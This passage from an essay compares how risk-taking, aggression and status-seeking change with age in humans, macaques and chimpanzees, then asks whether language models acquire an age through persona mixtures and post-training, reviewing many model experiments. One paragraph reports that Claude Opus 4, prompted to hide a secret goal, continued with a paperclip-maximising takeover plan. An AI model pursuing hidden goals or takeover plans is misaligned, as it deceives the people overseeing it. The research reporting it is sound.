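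Mediation analysis makes this check more systematic. Researchers estimate how much the brain measure changes with each year of age (*a*), and how much behaviour differs with the brain measure among people of the same age (*b*). They also estimate how much behaviour changes with each year of age among people with the same brain measure (*c*). In the simplest case, the total effect of age is *c* + *a* × *b*, and *a* × *b* is the part that the brain measure could account for. Hair colour would fail this test because grey-haired 60-year-olds are presumably no more cautious than other 60-year-olds, so *b* would be zero.

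Grubb and colleagues modelled tolerance for risk (*α*) with and without grey matter as a predictor. *α* fell by 0.003 for each year of age when the model left out grey matter, but by only 0.0004 when it included parietal grey matter, which still predicted tolerance for risk. They conclude that the loss of grey matter explains the change better than age itself does.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The standard error of the remaining age effect was 0.0017, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.0037 to 0.0029, which includes both zero and the original −0.003. With 52 people, the study can't rule out that age has as much effect among people with the same amount of grey matter as it does overall.

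Even a precise mediation analysis can't exclude a third cause, such as poor health, which might both shrink grey matter and make people cautious. Grubb and colleagues also scanned each person only once, so some of the differences between old and young participants may be generational. *High Self-Control Reduces Risk Preference* found the opposite relationship in 99 people. Those with more grey matter in a nearby part of the right parietal cortex gambled less. The two studies used different tasks, and Grubb and colleagues had already found their result in two earlier sets of data. But if losing parietal tissue makes people cautious in general, the relationship should not depend on the task. A stronger test would be to scan the same people over decades and check whether those who lose grey matter fastest are later the quickest to become cautious.

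### Older monkeys

In *Motivational Shifts in Aging Monkeys and the Origins of Social Selectivity*, Almeling, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2016) studied a large group of Barbary macaques of all ages at La Forêt des Singes, a park in France. They gave the macaques unfamiliar objects, showed them pictures of other monkeys and played them other monkeys' calls. They observed more than 100 animals, according to Scientific American's *Monkeys Turn into Grumpy Old Men, Too*.

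The monkeys that Almeling and colleagues studied lost interest in new objects by early adulthood, although this depended partly on whether food was available. Their interest in other monkeys lasted into old age, especially in friends and socially important individuals. Old females interacted less, even though others kept approaching them. Almeling and colleagues argue that a change like this can happen without awareness of how little time is left. The early loss of curiosity resembles the human decline in sensation seeking, but the researchers did not test whether older monkeys cared less about rank.

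A later experiment with the same species suggests that motivation can decline with age without self-control improving. *Differential ageing trajectories in motivation, inhibitory control and cognitive flexibility* found that older macaques were less likely to try to get food out of an apparatus, and that those over 20 gave up sooner on an impossible task. Among the monkeys that took part, age made no difference to how well they resisted reaching straight for the food. *Older Barbary macaques show limited capacity for self-regulation* adds that old monkeys are not especially good at avoiding dangerous encounters with others. If people resemble these monkeys, an old man may be calmer because he is less motivated, not because he has learned restraint.

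Researchers disagree about whether monkeys become more selective about their companions as they age. Siracusa, Negron-Del Valle and colleagues (2022), in *Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques*, followed the same animals over time and found that they became more selective. By contrast, *Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects* found that wild macaques had fewer companions as they aged without becoming more selective. Old monkeys may have fewer companions because they are frail or less motivated.

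### Male chimpanzees, rank and aggression

Chimpanzees are a closer comparison because they are one of our two nearest living relatives and can live for 50 to 60 years in the wild. *Social selectivity in aging wild chimpanzees*, by Rosati, Hagberg and colleagues, analysed 78,000 hours of observations made between 1995 and 2016 of a community in Kibale National Park, Uganda. They studied 21 males aged 15 to 58 and had an average of 10.6 years of data on each.

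Older male chimpanzees spent about as much time grooming others as younger males did, but they were less aggressive. Males reach their highest rank in early to mid-adulthood and then drop in rank, according to *Age-related change in adult chimpanzee social network integration*. Older males might therefore fight less only because they have lost rank, so Rosati and colleagues compared males of similar rank and found that aggression still fell with age.

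The result was weaker when the researchers analysed each kind of aggression separately. Attacks on particular individuals, such as chasing and biting, clearly became less frequent, but the decline in displays without a target was not statistically significant. The adjustment for rank was also rough, because it used only three categories. They did not adjust for physical strength, and a frail male of 45 may avoid fights because he would lose them. Rosati and colleagues suggest that older chimpanzees may instead react less strongly to provocation, but they did not measure emotion.

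Friendships also became more mutual with age. Rosati and colleagues counted two males as mutual friends if each sat near the other more than he usually sat near other males. At 15, males had on average 0.9 mutual friends and 2.1 one-sided friends, who did not return the preference. At 40, they had 3.0 mutual friends and 0.6 one-sided ones.

Chimpanzees make a similar turn to close companions as they age, and there is no evidence that they can imagine their own deaths. This challenges Carstensen's theory that people make the change because they know their time is short. But the change could have different causes in the two species. The people who stopped preferring familiar company when they imagined 20 extra years of life were still responding to the time they expected to have. Awareness of time may strengthen a tendency that people would have anyway.

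Young males often sought out older males as companions, even though the older males were losing rank. This looks a little like prestige, and Rosati and colleagues speculate that older chimpanzees have useful social knowledge. However, *Age-related change in adult chimpanzee social network integration* found that other males groomed ageing males less than their falling rank alone would predict. If young males admired older males, we would expect more grooming. Young males may instead prefer to sit near old males because old males are less likely to attack them.

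### Risk-taking in chimpanzees

The most daring chimpanzees are much younger than human teenagers, who are known for dangerous stunts. In *Chimpanzee locomotor risk-taking points to the importance of parental and alloparental supervision* (2026), Murray, MacLatchy and Sarringhaus recorded how often wild chimpanzees let go of every branch to leap or drop through the trees, where falls are a major cause of injury. The table compares their results with those in *Chimpanzee and Human Risk Preferences Show Key Similarities* (2023), for which Haux, Engelmann and colleagues used keepers' ratings and a choice task in two African sanctuaries.

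| Measure | Chimpanzees | Riskiest age | Sex difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaps and drops in trees | Over 100, aged 2 to 65 | 2 to 5 | None found |
| Keepers' ratings of willingness to take risks | 86, aged 2 to 40 | Young adulthood | Males higher |
| One piece of food, or an even chance of two or none | 55, aged 6 to 35 | Little difference, slightly less risk in adulthood | Males slightly bolder |

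In an article for The Conversation, *Risks young chimps take as they swing through the trees*, MacLatchy and Sarringhaus report that infant chimpanzees aged 2 to 5 were three times as likely as adults to leap or drop, and adolescents twice as likely. They suggest that human children would be just as reckless if adults let them. Chimpanzee mothers can't effectively restrain their offspring after age 2, and 82 per cent of the infants seen leaping or dropping were out of their mothers' reach. Human parents and relatives watch small children closely and supervise them less as they grow up, which may be why dangerous behaviour in humans peaks in adolescence.

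This idea fits the evidence that youth crime fell as teenagers spent less unsupervised time out with friends. But the chimpanzees' early peak could have other explanations. MacLatchy and Sarringhaus point out that adults are heavier and have less flexible bones, so their falls are more often fatal. A small chimpanzee may also have to leap across a gap that an adult can reach across. In either case, an infant's leaps would not show that it likes danger more than an adult does.

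The keepers' ratings are more relevant to rank, because one question asked how willing each animal was to take risks to rise in the hierarchy. Ratings on this question were highest in young adulthood, and the gap between males and females was larger than for any other kind of risk (0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 4). Across all the questions, ratings also rose and fell more with age in males than in females. Wilson and Daly's theory of competition for mates predicts this pattern, which was mostly absent from the human surveys.

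Keepers might have rated young males as reckless because they expected them to be. The keepers agreed closely with each other, but a shared stereotype could also explain that. The choice task is some evidence that the ratings reflect real behaviour, since animals rated higher for general risk-taking chose the uncertain food more often (correlation 0.36, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.60). The link between ratings and tasks is usually weaker in people. Haux and colleagues compared chimpanzees of different ages at one time, and the oldest was 40, so their study can't show how willingness to take risks changes in old age.

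Alexandra Rosati's later research, described in *Young chimpanzees and human teens share risk-taking behaviors* (2023), found that adolescent chimpanzees share some risk-taking behaviors with human teenagers but may be less impulsive.

### What changes without human culture

Male chimpanzees become less aggressive with age, so a decline of this kind doesn't require human institutions such as jobs, courts and marriage. This supports Hirschi and Gottfredson's view that ageing itself has some effect. Institutions could still change when the decline happens. Arrests for assault peak in the late forties in South Korea and much earlier in the United States, and nothing in the chimpanzee data explains a gap that large.

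A 40-year-old male chimpanzee has held a rank, made allies and lost fights, so his calmness could come from social experience as well as from physical ageing. Researchers could separate the two by comparing males of the same age and strength who reached high rank early, late or never.

None of these studies measured how much an animal wanted rank. An old male who no longer attacks his rivals may have lost interest in rising, or he may want to rise as much as ever and know that he would lose. Researchers can ask a retired manager which is true, but with chimpanzees they would have to watch what old males do when an opportunity arises, such as the death of a high-ranking rival.

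Female chimpanzees reliably rise in rank as they get older, so ageing does not always mean losing status. Rosati and colleagues left females out because females socialise less than males, so their results don't show whether females become less aggressive as they rise in rank.

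## How a model trained on text could acquire an age

A language model has no ageing body and no job or family. If it takes risks or competes for rank as people of a particular age do, the resemblance must come from the text it learned from or from the training its developer added afterwards.

### A mixture of speakers

A base model often has to predict what someone will write next without knowing who that person is. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Minwoo Kang and colleagues describe the result as a mixture over possible speakers. Let *c* be the text so far, *u* the next thing someone writes, and *z* the speaker, including their personality, mood, beliefs and goals. Then, adding up over all possible speakers,

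p(*u* | *c*) = Σ p(*u* | *c*, *z*) × p(*z* | *c*)

Here p(*z* | *c*) is the probability that the speaker is *z* given the text so far, *c*, and p(*u* | *c*, *z*) is the probability that speaker *z* would then write *u*. Nobody labels the speakers in the training text, but a model that can infer who is writing will predict the next words better. Kang and colleagues did not test age, but *z* should include age wherever people of different ages would write different things.

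The formula only sorts replies by speaker, so it always holds for the people who wrote the text, but it holds for a model only as far as the model's predictions match what those people write. To check whether they match, Kang and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 1,024 Reddit discussions and collected eight possible next comments for each. They compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models, and told the post-trained versions to write as the Reddit user.

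| Measure | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the comments people wrote (1 means indistinguishable) | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Effective number of different comments, out of 8 | 6.2 to 6.5 | 3.3 to 5.1 |

Qwen2.5-14B illustrates the change. The base version predicted human comments about as well as its own. Its uncertainty about each piece of text was equivalent to choosing among 13 equally likely candidates for human comments and 16 for its own. For the post-trained version, the figures were 32 for human comments and under 3 for its own.

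These measures concern wording and meaning in general. A model could phrase eight comments differently and recommend the same bet in all of them, so the experiment doesn't show how varied the models are in their willingness to take risks. The advantage of base models also had exceptions, since two post-trained models matched human text slightly better than their base versions did in conversations about booking restaurants and similar tasks.

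### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has writers of only three ages, who all face the same choice between a risky option and a safe one.

| Writer's age | Share of the corpus | Chance of choosing the risky option | Chance of mentioning grandchildren | Share once the text mentions grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 40 | 35% | 0.4 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 70 | 15% | 0.2 | 0.60 | 69% |

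When nothing in the text indicates the speaker's age, the model chooses the risky option with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 47 per cent. A researcher who compared this figure with the human figures might conclude that the model behaves like someone of about 33, even though the corpus contains nobody of that age.

Now suppose the text mentions grandchildren. Multiplying each age's share by the chance of mentioning them at that age gives 0.005, 0.035 and 0.09, which add up to 0.13. Dividing each number by 0.13 gives the shares in the last column, and the probability of the risky choice falls to 27 per cent. The change in the text alone has raised the model's apparent age to about 60.

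Experimenters can also set a model to give only its most likely answer. The safe option is more likely in both cases, so the model would never take the risk, with or without the grandchildren. It would seem to have a fixed disposition, more cautious than that of the 70-year-olds, who take the risk one time in five. But if the text instead mentioned an exam next week, and the chances of such a mention were 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01 at the three ages, the probability of the risky choice would be 58 per cent, and the same model would take the risk every time. To detect a mixture, experimenters have to read the probabilities directly or collect many answers at random.

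Even a figure of 47 per cent does not prove a mixture, since a model with a single disposition could also take the risk 47 per cent of the time. Asking two similar questions in a row can distinguish these cases. In a mixture, a risky first answer makes it more likely that the speaker is young, which raises the probability of a second risky answer to 51 per cent. After a safe first answer, that probability is 43 per cent. With a single disposition, it stays at 47 per cent whatever the first answer was. The difference is small, and a model may repeat its earlier answer for other reasons, so the experimenter would need many pairs of questions that look different from each other.

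### Authors, characters and the people they describe

At 70, the imaginary man born in 1956 writes a memoir. In one chapter he drives too fast and argues with a policeman. In another he complains about his grandson's driving. The author is 70 throughout, but the character arguing with the policeman is 20, and the grandson, who never speaks, is 19.

A model can learn something different from the narration, the argument and the complaint. The narration is evidence of how a 70-year-old writes and what he approves of. The argument is evidence of how a 20-year-old talks, but only as a 70-year-old remembers or imagines it. The complaint is evidence of what old people think of young drivers, and could teach a model that young people are reckless even if the grandson drives carefully.

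When the next words belong to a character, the mixture therefore has two layers. Writing *a* for the author and *h* for the character, and adding up over both, it becomes

p(*u* | *c*) = Σ p(*u* | *c*, *a*, *h*) × p(*h* | *c*, *a*) × p(*a* | *c*)

A model that speaks as a 20-year-old may partly reproduce what older novelists think 20-year-olds are like. If authors exaggerate the differences between ages, the model will too.

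Kang and colleagues also point out that text records what people say, not what they do. Someone who lost his savings on a bet has more to write about than someone who turned the bet down. If writers of every age prefer to write about risks they took, all three probabilities in the worked example would be higher in the corpus than in real life.

### The ages in the training text

Kang and colleagues say it is still an open question which groups of people are over-represented in a base model's mixture. The available data on age are indirect.

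*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found that home pages, news articles and blogs make up over 65 per cent of the documents in web crawls. In the corpus that *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted by type, 22.9 per cent was personal blogs and 9.0 per cent news articles. People mostly write news articles and company home pages as part of their jobs, so probably few of these writers are teenagers or pensioners, but anyone can write a blog. One common quality filter would reduce the share of blogs to 16.2 per cent, and another would raise it to 26.0 per cent. If bloggers are younger than other writers, a developer who changes the filter also changes the mix of writers' ages in the training data, probably without noticing.

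*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) adds that the training corpora commonly used at the time over-represented people in socially dominant positions, and that some of the text was probably mostly formal. This probably also favours adults with established careers.

An age group's share of a corpus depends on how much text the group wrote, not how many writers it had. If equal numbers of 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds contributed, but the young wrote four times as much, they would supply 80 per cent of the words. Researchers can rarely check this, because most authors do not give their age. *Reviews Matter* (2018) collected 28.5 million chapters from Fanfiction.net, a site for amateur stories about existing characters, but its analysis of age covered only 3.7 million of them. It also excluded 24,792 authors whose profiles implied that they were under 10.

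A model could still pick up an author's age from the writing itself. *PART* (2022) pooled posts by bloggers of the same age and found that the pooled writing fell into three groups: teenagers, young adults and the middle-aged. Pooling removes most of the differences between individuals, so a single post may reveal much less.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hesitant. Claude Fable 5 matched it correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42 and usually attributed it to the 28-year-old. When the models had to estimate the writer's age without a list of options, even the best model was right only a third of the time.

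Lee chose only three texts, and chose them because they defied expectations, so they can't show how often models go wrong. Guessing that a formal writer is an adult is usually sensible. But if a base model also gives adult speakers more weight when the text is formal, it may answer a formally worded question with an adult's caution even when a teenager asked it.

The authors of books used for training differ in generation as well as age. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) cites an investigation of LibGen, a collection of pirated books that developers have used for training. About 635,000 of its non-fiction books came out before 2000 and 1.3 million afterwards. An author who was 40 in 1970 was born 50 years before a blogger who was 40 in 2020, so a model that resembled 40-year-olds would combine very different generations.

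Fictional characters are mostly adults, at least in older novels. In *S-VoCAL*, Berthe-Pardo, Michel and colleagues (2026) had two people label the ages of 293 characters from novels published before 1940. They counted 242 adults, 25 seniors, 16 children and 10 teenagers, so these books offer few examples of people at the age when offending has classically peaked. But the label "adult" is too broad to show whether the typical character is 25 or 50. The balance of ages also depends on the author and period. *Understanding Social Structures from Contemporary Literary Fiction using Character Interaction Graph* (2023) found more old characters in the novels of the Bengali writer Bankim than in contemporary Bengali fiction.

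Stories written by models tend to have younger protagonists. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models write 594 stories about everyday topics such as online banking and making friends. When the prompt mentioned only "a person", the protagonist was typically a younger adult and hardly ever middle-aged. This default age for characters need not be the model's own, just as a 60-year-old novelist can write about 25-year-olds. The prompts asked for a story "for" a person, so a model might have taken "a person" to mean the reader. But if developers train later models on stories like these, middle-aged characters will become rarer in the training data.

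### How post-training could narrow the mixture

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues treats post-training as evidence about who the assistant is. The base model starts with a distribution over personas. Each training example pairs a prompt *x* with a reply *y* that the developer wants, and personas that would have given that reply gain weight:

new weight of *z* ∝ old weight of *z* × p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

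Suppose the developer in the worked example reinforces patient replies, which writers aged 20, 40 and 70 give with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. After ten such examples, the 20-year-olds' share falls from 50 per cent to 0.2 per cent and the 70-year-olds' rises from 15 to 72 per cent. The model now takes the risk 26 per cent of the time, although the developer never trained it on age or risk.

The calculation assumes that patient and impatient people differ only in age, but some 20-year-olds are patient. A model that can distinguish them from other 20-year-olds could keep its mixture of ages and drop only the impatient people of each age.

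Marks and colleagues describe experiments which suggest that training a model on a narrow behavior can change its other traits. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. Another model, trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one from the first film when told that the year was 1984. These experiments changed the speaker's era and character rather than age, but vocabulary also gives clues to a speaker's age, so training on style could plausibly shift that too.

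The personas in the mixture also include fictional AIs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged this particular goal. An ambitious model may therefore have learned its ambition from characters that do not age, in which case it would be a mistake to ask which human age it matches.

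Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined how three openly available models represent the assistant. They had each model play up to 275 roles, recorded its average internal activity in each role, and calculated the directions along which these averages differed most. The main direction ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to consultants and reviewers. The default assistant lay within 3 per cent of the full range from the consultants' end. On each of the next nine directions, it was far from both ends.

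In each model, the role of "teenager" stood out on one of these other directions. None of these directions simply measured age, so the assistant's position near the middle doesn't imply a middle-aged persona. In two of the models, the direction seemed to run from collective beings such as swarms to individuals, and teenagers were at the same end as amateurs and procrastinators.

The assistant's traits look more like an adult's than a teenager's. Depending on the model, it was closest to traits such as calm, patient and methodical, and furthest from traits such as impulsive and flippant. Lu and colleagues also pushed two base models towards the assistant's end of the main direction and had them complete the phrase "My job is to". The completions increasingly described therapists, consultants and similar professionals. Few people in these jobs are teenagers or very old, so the assistant may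 have inherited the manner of working adults. However, a calm manner is weak evidence about ambition, because many calm professionals want to be promoted.

Post-training also tied the models only loosely to this persona. They stayed close to it when answering coding questions but drifted from it in emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position along the main direction. Even if the default assistant has an adult's dispositions, it may not keep them throughout a conversation. Lu and colleagues did not study frontier models, which may be more stable.

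Developers can also add a persona that the training text never contained. Minder and colleagues describe the usual assistant as a patchwork of existing voices. They tried to replace it by adding short first-person reflections, based on a set of principles, to about a tenth of the training documents from the start of pretraining. In moral dilemmas, the resulting models gave most weight to truthfulness and justice, whereas the comparison models favoured learning and creativity. Adding the same reflections only near the end of pretraining did not change these priorities. The models were small (at most 3 billion parameters), but the result suggests that priorities are easier to set early in training than to change later.

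### The case for each answer

A typical age is most plausible in an assistant. Its developer wants one consistent voice, that voice seems to be based on helpful professionals, and people at work probably wrote much of the training text. If models learn related traits together, as the bird names suggest, then an assistant that learns a professional manner should also learn other dispositions of working adults, including moderate caution with money and some interest in promotion. This explanation would be weaker if the assistant consistently rated its willingness to take risks as 70-year-olds do and its wish for status as 20-year-olds do.

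Matching a model to an age will be difficult. In the German panel, the self-ratings of 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds differed by less than a point, so if rewording the question moves a model's rating by a full point, the rating can't identify an age.

The argument for a mixture of ages is strongest for base models, because pretraining trains a model to match its probabilities to the mix of people who might have written the text. Marks and colleagues expect part of the mixture to survive post-training, since context still affects which version of the assistant appears. Testing for a mixture requires a clue that changes the speaker's likely age without changing what is at stake. Slang or a childhood television programme would be a better clue than grandchildren, because someone with grandchildren may have more to lose. If a base model could predict the speaker's age from such clues but its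 choices did not depend on them, it would not be reproducing a mixture of ages.

Other evidence suggests that a model would have no age. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality part of *z* largely independent of the context, which removes the main way the clues could affect it. Developers who reinforce honesty, patience or firmness have no reason to aim for a combination found at any human age. Marks and colleagues list desirable traits that are rare in human characters, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory.

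This answer would be hard to defend if training a model only to be more patient also changed several of its other dispositions in the way they change with age in people. Its appetite for bets, promotion and new experiences would have to fall in roughly the same proportions as between young and old people. The experimenter would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that patient people differ in these ways from impatient people of the same age.

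### Knowing about ageing without ageing

Novels, diaries and psychology papers describe how people mellow with age. A model trained on them can predict that a man of 70 will probably turn down a bet he would have taken at 20. In the mixture formula, this knowledge is part of p(*u* | *c*, *z*), which changes with the age in *z*. But *z* describes the speaker whose words the model is predicting, and nothing in the formula increases as the model itself gets older. An ambitious model could therefore explain why people lose ambition with age while its own ambition stays at the level it had on release.

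Diaries illustrate the difference. Kang and colleagues note that diaries are among the few kinds of training text that follow one person over months or years, and are using simulated entries to explore how behaviour changes. A model that continued the imaginary man's diary from 1976 to 2026 might show him gradually calming down. The model would need only minutes to write those entries, and could then start another diary in which he is 20 again.

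Some changes do build up while a model is in use. Lu and colleagues found drift within conversations, but it depends on what the user writes, and a new conversation starts again from the default. An agent that keeps notes for many years is a harder case, because it might use them to predict what someone with such long experience would do, and so become more cautious as they accumulate. An experimenter could test this without waiting years by giving two copies of the agent the same notes, dated over one week for one copy and over forty years for the other. If only the second copy became more cautious, the cause would be what the model had learned about human ageing, and changing its dates to the one-week range would remove the added caution.

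## Experiments on age in language models

Most researchers who study age in language models tell the model how old to be and see how its answers change. Only a few leave age out of the prompt and check which age group the model resembles, although that is the more direct way to find out whether a model has an age of its own.

### Models given no age

Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, compared six early models, including the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, with about 94,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. The questions covered 13 categories of social, political, economic and religious values. The researchers asked the models each question in eight ways, averaged the replies, and calculated how far each model's answers were from those of six age groups in each country. In the United States and China, the models' answers were generally closest to those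 of younger people, with exceptions in categories such as happiness and well-being. This tendency was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

A model's answers can be closest to young people's and still be far from them. Suppose 20-year-olds average 5 on a ten-point question about religion, 70-year-olds average 7, and a model answers 1. The model is closest to the 20-year-olds, but it is 4 points away from them, while the two age groups are only 2 points apart. Liu, Maturi and colleagues found model answers that were far from those of every age group. They suspect that post-training makes a model's positions more extreme than most people's.

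The newer *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better educated people. The paper names education, income, occupation and religion as the main divides, but not age, so any lean towards one age group is probably weaker. Education may also explain part of the lean towards the young in earlier results, because in many countries young people have had more schooling than their grandparents.

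Wightman and colleagues asked each model each question 20 times. If a model imitates a mixture of ages, its repeated answers should vary, at least on questions that old and young people answer differently. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77 per cent of the questions it answered, while DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15 per cent. This consistency is evidence against a mixture of ages in Claude Opus 4.6, but DeepSeek's answers may vary for reasons unrelated to age. The survey includes a short version of Schwartz's values questionnaire, so the same data could be used to find which age group each model most resembles on power and achievement.

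Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three models fill in a brokerage firm's questionnaire 100 times as "an individual investor", and then again as investors of different ages. The results could suggest what age a model's appetite for risk corresponds to. The table shows the average risk tolerance scores.

| Investor in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
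|---|---|---|---|
| No age given | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 30s | 27.0 | 24.0 | 20.3 |
| In their 40s | 23.3 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |

With no age given, GPT-4o scored between its own versions of investors in their thirties and forties, and Llama between its versions of investors in their forties and fifties. Gemini scored below all four of its age groups. GPT-4o also scored 24.7 when the prompt described an investor with some experience and no stated age, and Gemini scored 20.0 for the same description. These default scores therefore fit a moderately experienced investor of any age, so GPT-4o's score doesn't show that it invests like someone of about 40. Experience is likely to be confused with age here because the questionnaire's risk score includes answers about investment knowledge and past investments. The age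 groups are also each model's own portrayals, which may differ from how people of those ages answer.

### Risk-taking by models told an age

A model might describe young people as bold without making bolder choices when it plays one. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested both the judgements and the choices of two small open models, Llama3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. It used 400 short descriptions of imaginary people, 100 in each of four age groups. Each model first labelled every person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. It then played the person, first dividing $10 between a fund of American shares and a government bond, then choosing between lotteries and guaranteed sums.

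| Age of imaginary person | Labelled risk-loving (Llama, OLMo) | Dollars put in shares (Llama, OLMo) | Exponent *α* for gains (Llama, OLMo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 34%, 44% | 6.5, 7.0 | 1.222, 1.005 |
| 30–40 | 25%, 42% | 5.8, 7.0 | 1.218, 1.005 |
| 40–50 | 25%, 33% | 6.2, 6.9 | 1.219, 1.005 |
| 50–60 | 12%, 22% | 4.3, 6.4 | 1.215, 1.005 |

The share of people labelled risk-loving fell by 22 percentage points in both models. Investment in shares also fell, though not steadily, and only slightly in OLMo. The last column shows *α*, the same kind of exponent that Grubb and colleagues estimated for people. A lower *α* means more caution, and a value above 1 means a preference for gambling. Liu, Yang and Tam found no significant differences between age groups in *α* or in the corresponding parameters for losses.

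This looks like the human pattern, in which self-ratings of risk-taking fall with age while choices in the laboratory hardly change, but the cause is probably different. Llama labelled 44 per cent of the men risk-loving and only 4 per cent of the women, yet its *α* was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women. If the descriptions had affected its lottery choices at all, such a large difference in labels should have come with a difference in *α*. The models probably gave much the same answers whichever description they were given, in which case the lottery results are not evidence about age.

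The labels may also reflect more than age, because the descriptions include details such as jobs and hobbies. Another model, Qwen2.5, wrote the descriptions, and the published example is a 28-year-old cybersecurity engineer who enters programming contests and is interested in day trading. If Qwen2.5 gave young people more daring jobs and hobbies, the labels would change with age even if the stated age had no effect on Llama or OLMo. Changing only the age in each description would show whether it has an effect.

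Liu, Yang and Tam then trained the models to prefer statements about risk that fitted each person's label. They report that this brought the models' complex choices closer to the labels. But the models had produced the labels, so the training taught them to act on their own assumptions about people.

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the lottery choices of GPT-4o and o1-mini with those of 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave the models each participant's age, gender, education, income and city, and had them choose in that person's place. GPT-4o was more cautious than the participants in all four cities, while the smaller o1-mini was more cautious in three and bolder in Hong Kong.

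Some of these differences were large. One of the Sydney lotteries pays 20 or 0.5 with equal chances, an average of 10.25. Someone with the Sydney participants' average risk aversion would swap it for a guaranteed 7.3, while someone with GPT-4o's average risk aversion would accept a guaranteed 1.7. This is poor evidence that GPT-4o has an old person's dispositions, because age makes little difference to most such choices in people. The language of the prompt also mattered. In the Nanjing comparison, the measure of risk aversion was 0.13 for the participants, 0.36 for GPT-4o with English prompts and 0.95 for GPT-4o with Chinese prompts. Matching GPT-4o to a human age from these scores could therefore give a different age in each language.

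### Personality, values and emotions

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared how five broad personality traits change with age in simulated and real people. They had a DeepSeek model write profiles of 600 imaginary people based on census data, then answer a 120-item questionnaire as each of them. Extraversion and openness to experience fell more steeply with age in the simulated people than in real people. Neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and moody, was lower than in real people at every age and hardly changed.

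The curves were closer to the human ones when the profiles were more realistic. The overall distance from the human curves was 70 with the standard profiles and 63 when the prompt told the model not to make the person look perfect. It fell to 51 when DeepSeek wrote the profiles as a novelist would, and to 24 when DeepSeek played existing literary characters. However, extraversion was further from the human curve with the novelist-style profiles than with the standard ones.

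Bai and colleagues conclude that a model needs detailed, realistic profiles to simulate human personality. The literary characters may also have done well because DeepSeek's training data included the novels or criticism of them. In that case, the model reproduced the novelists' ideas about how people of different ages behave. Extraversion is also too broad a trait to show much about dominance, because assertiveness, one of its parts, rises in people until middle age.

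*Value Portrait* (2025) tested GPT-4o on Schwartz's values, which include power, while the model played people in four age bands from 20–39 to 80 and over. Its values followed no consistent pattern with age. In European survey data, the importance of conformity, tradition and security rises steadily with age. GPT-4o's training text must have included the idea that older people value tradition many times, so this result suggests that a model won't necessarily reproduce an age difference in a questionnaire, even if it has learned about that difference.

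The clearest evidence that models share a stereotype of old age comes from an experiment on emotions. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models that can process images to rate the pleasantness of 900 photographs as a young, middle-aged or older adult would, and compared the results with ratings from 822 people. Sixteen of the models gave lower average ratings as an older adult than as a young one, whereas older people, if anything, gave slightly higher ratings than young people.

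The models also agreed with each other about which photographs an older person would rate differently, with an average correlation of 0.43. But the differences they predicted had an average correlation of only 0.03 with the actual differences in people's ratings by age, after the researchers adjusted for how pleasant each photograph was overall. Only 41 of the participants were 60 or older, but the result was much the same when the researchers used everyone over 50. The researchers also tried telling one model to avoid age stereotypes, but this did not bring its ratings closer to people's.

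Another prompt described "a retired person" without giving an age. The models' ratings changed on many of the same photographs as they had for the older adult, with a median correlation of 0.75, and their descriptions again mentioned memories more often. The changes for a "cautious person" were less similar, with a correlation of 0.46. An indirect clue can therefore have much the same effect as a stated age, as the mixture account predicts. But retirement strongly implies old age, so the experiment can't separate the effect of retirement from the effect of age. The experiment also concerned feelings about photographs, and a model's stereotype of old people's risk-taking could be more accurate.

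### Predicting real participants

In most of these experiments, the model plays an imaginary person, so its answers can't be checked against a real person's. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) instead tested how well models predict what real people did. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. For each response, they measured the probability that a model assigned to what the participant chose. A higher probability means a better prediction.

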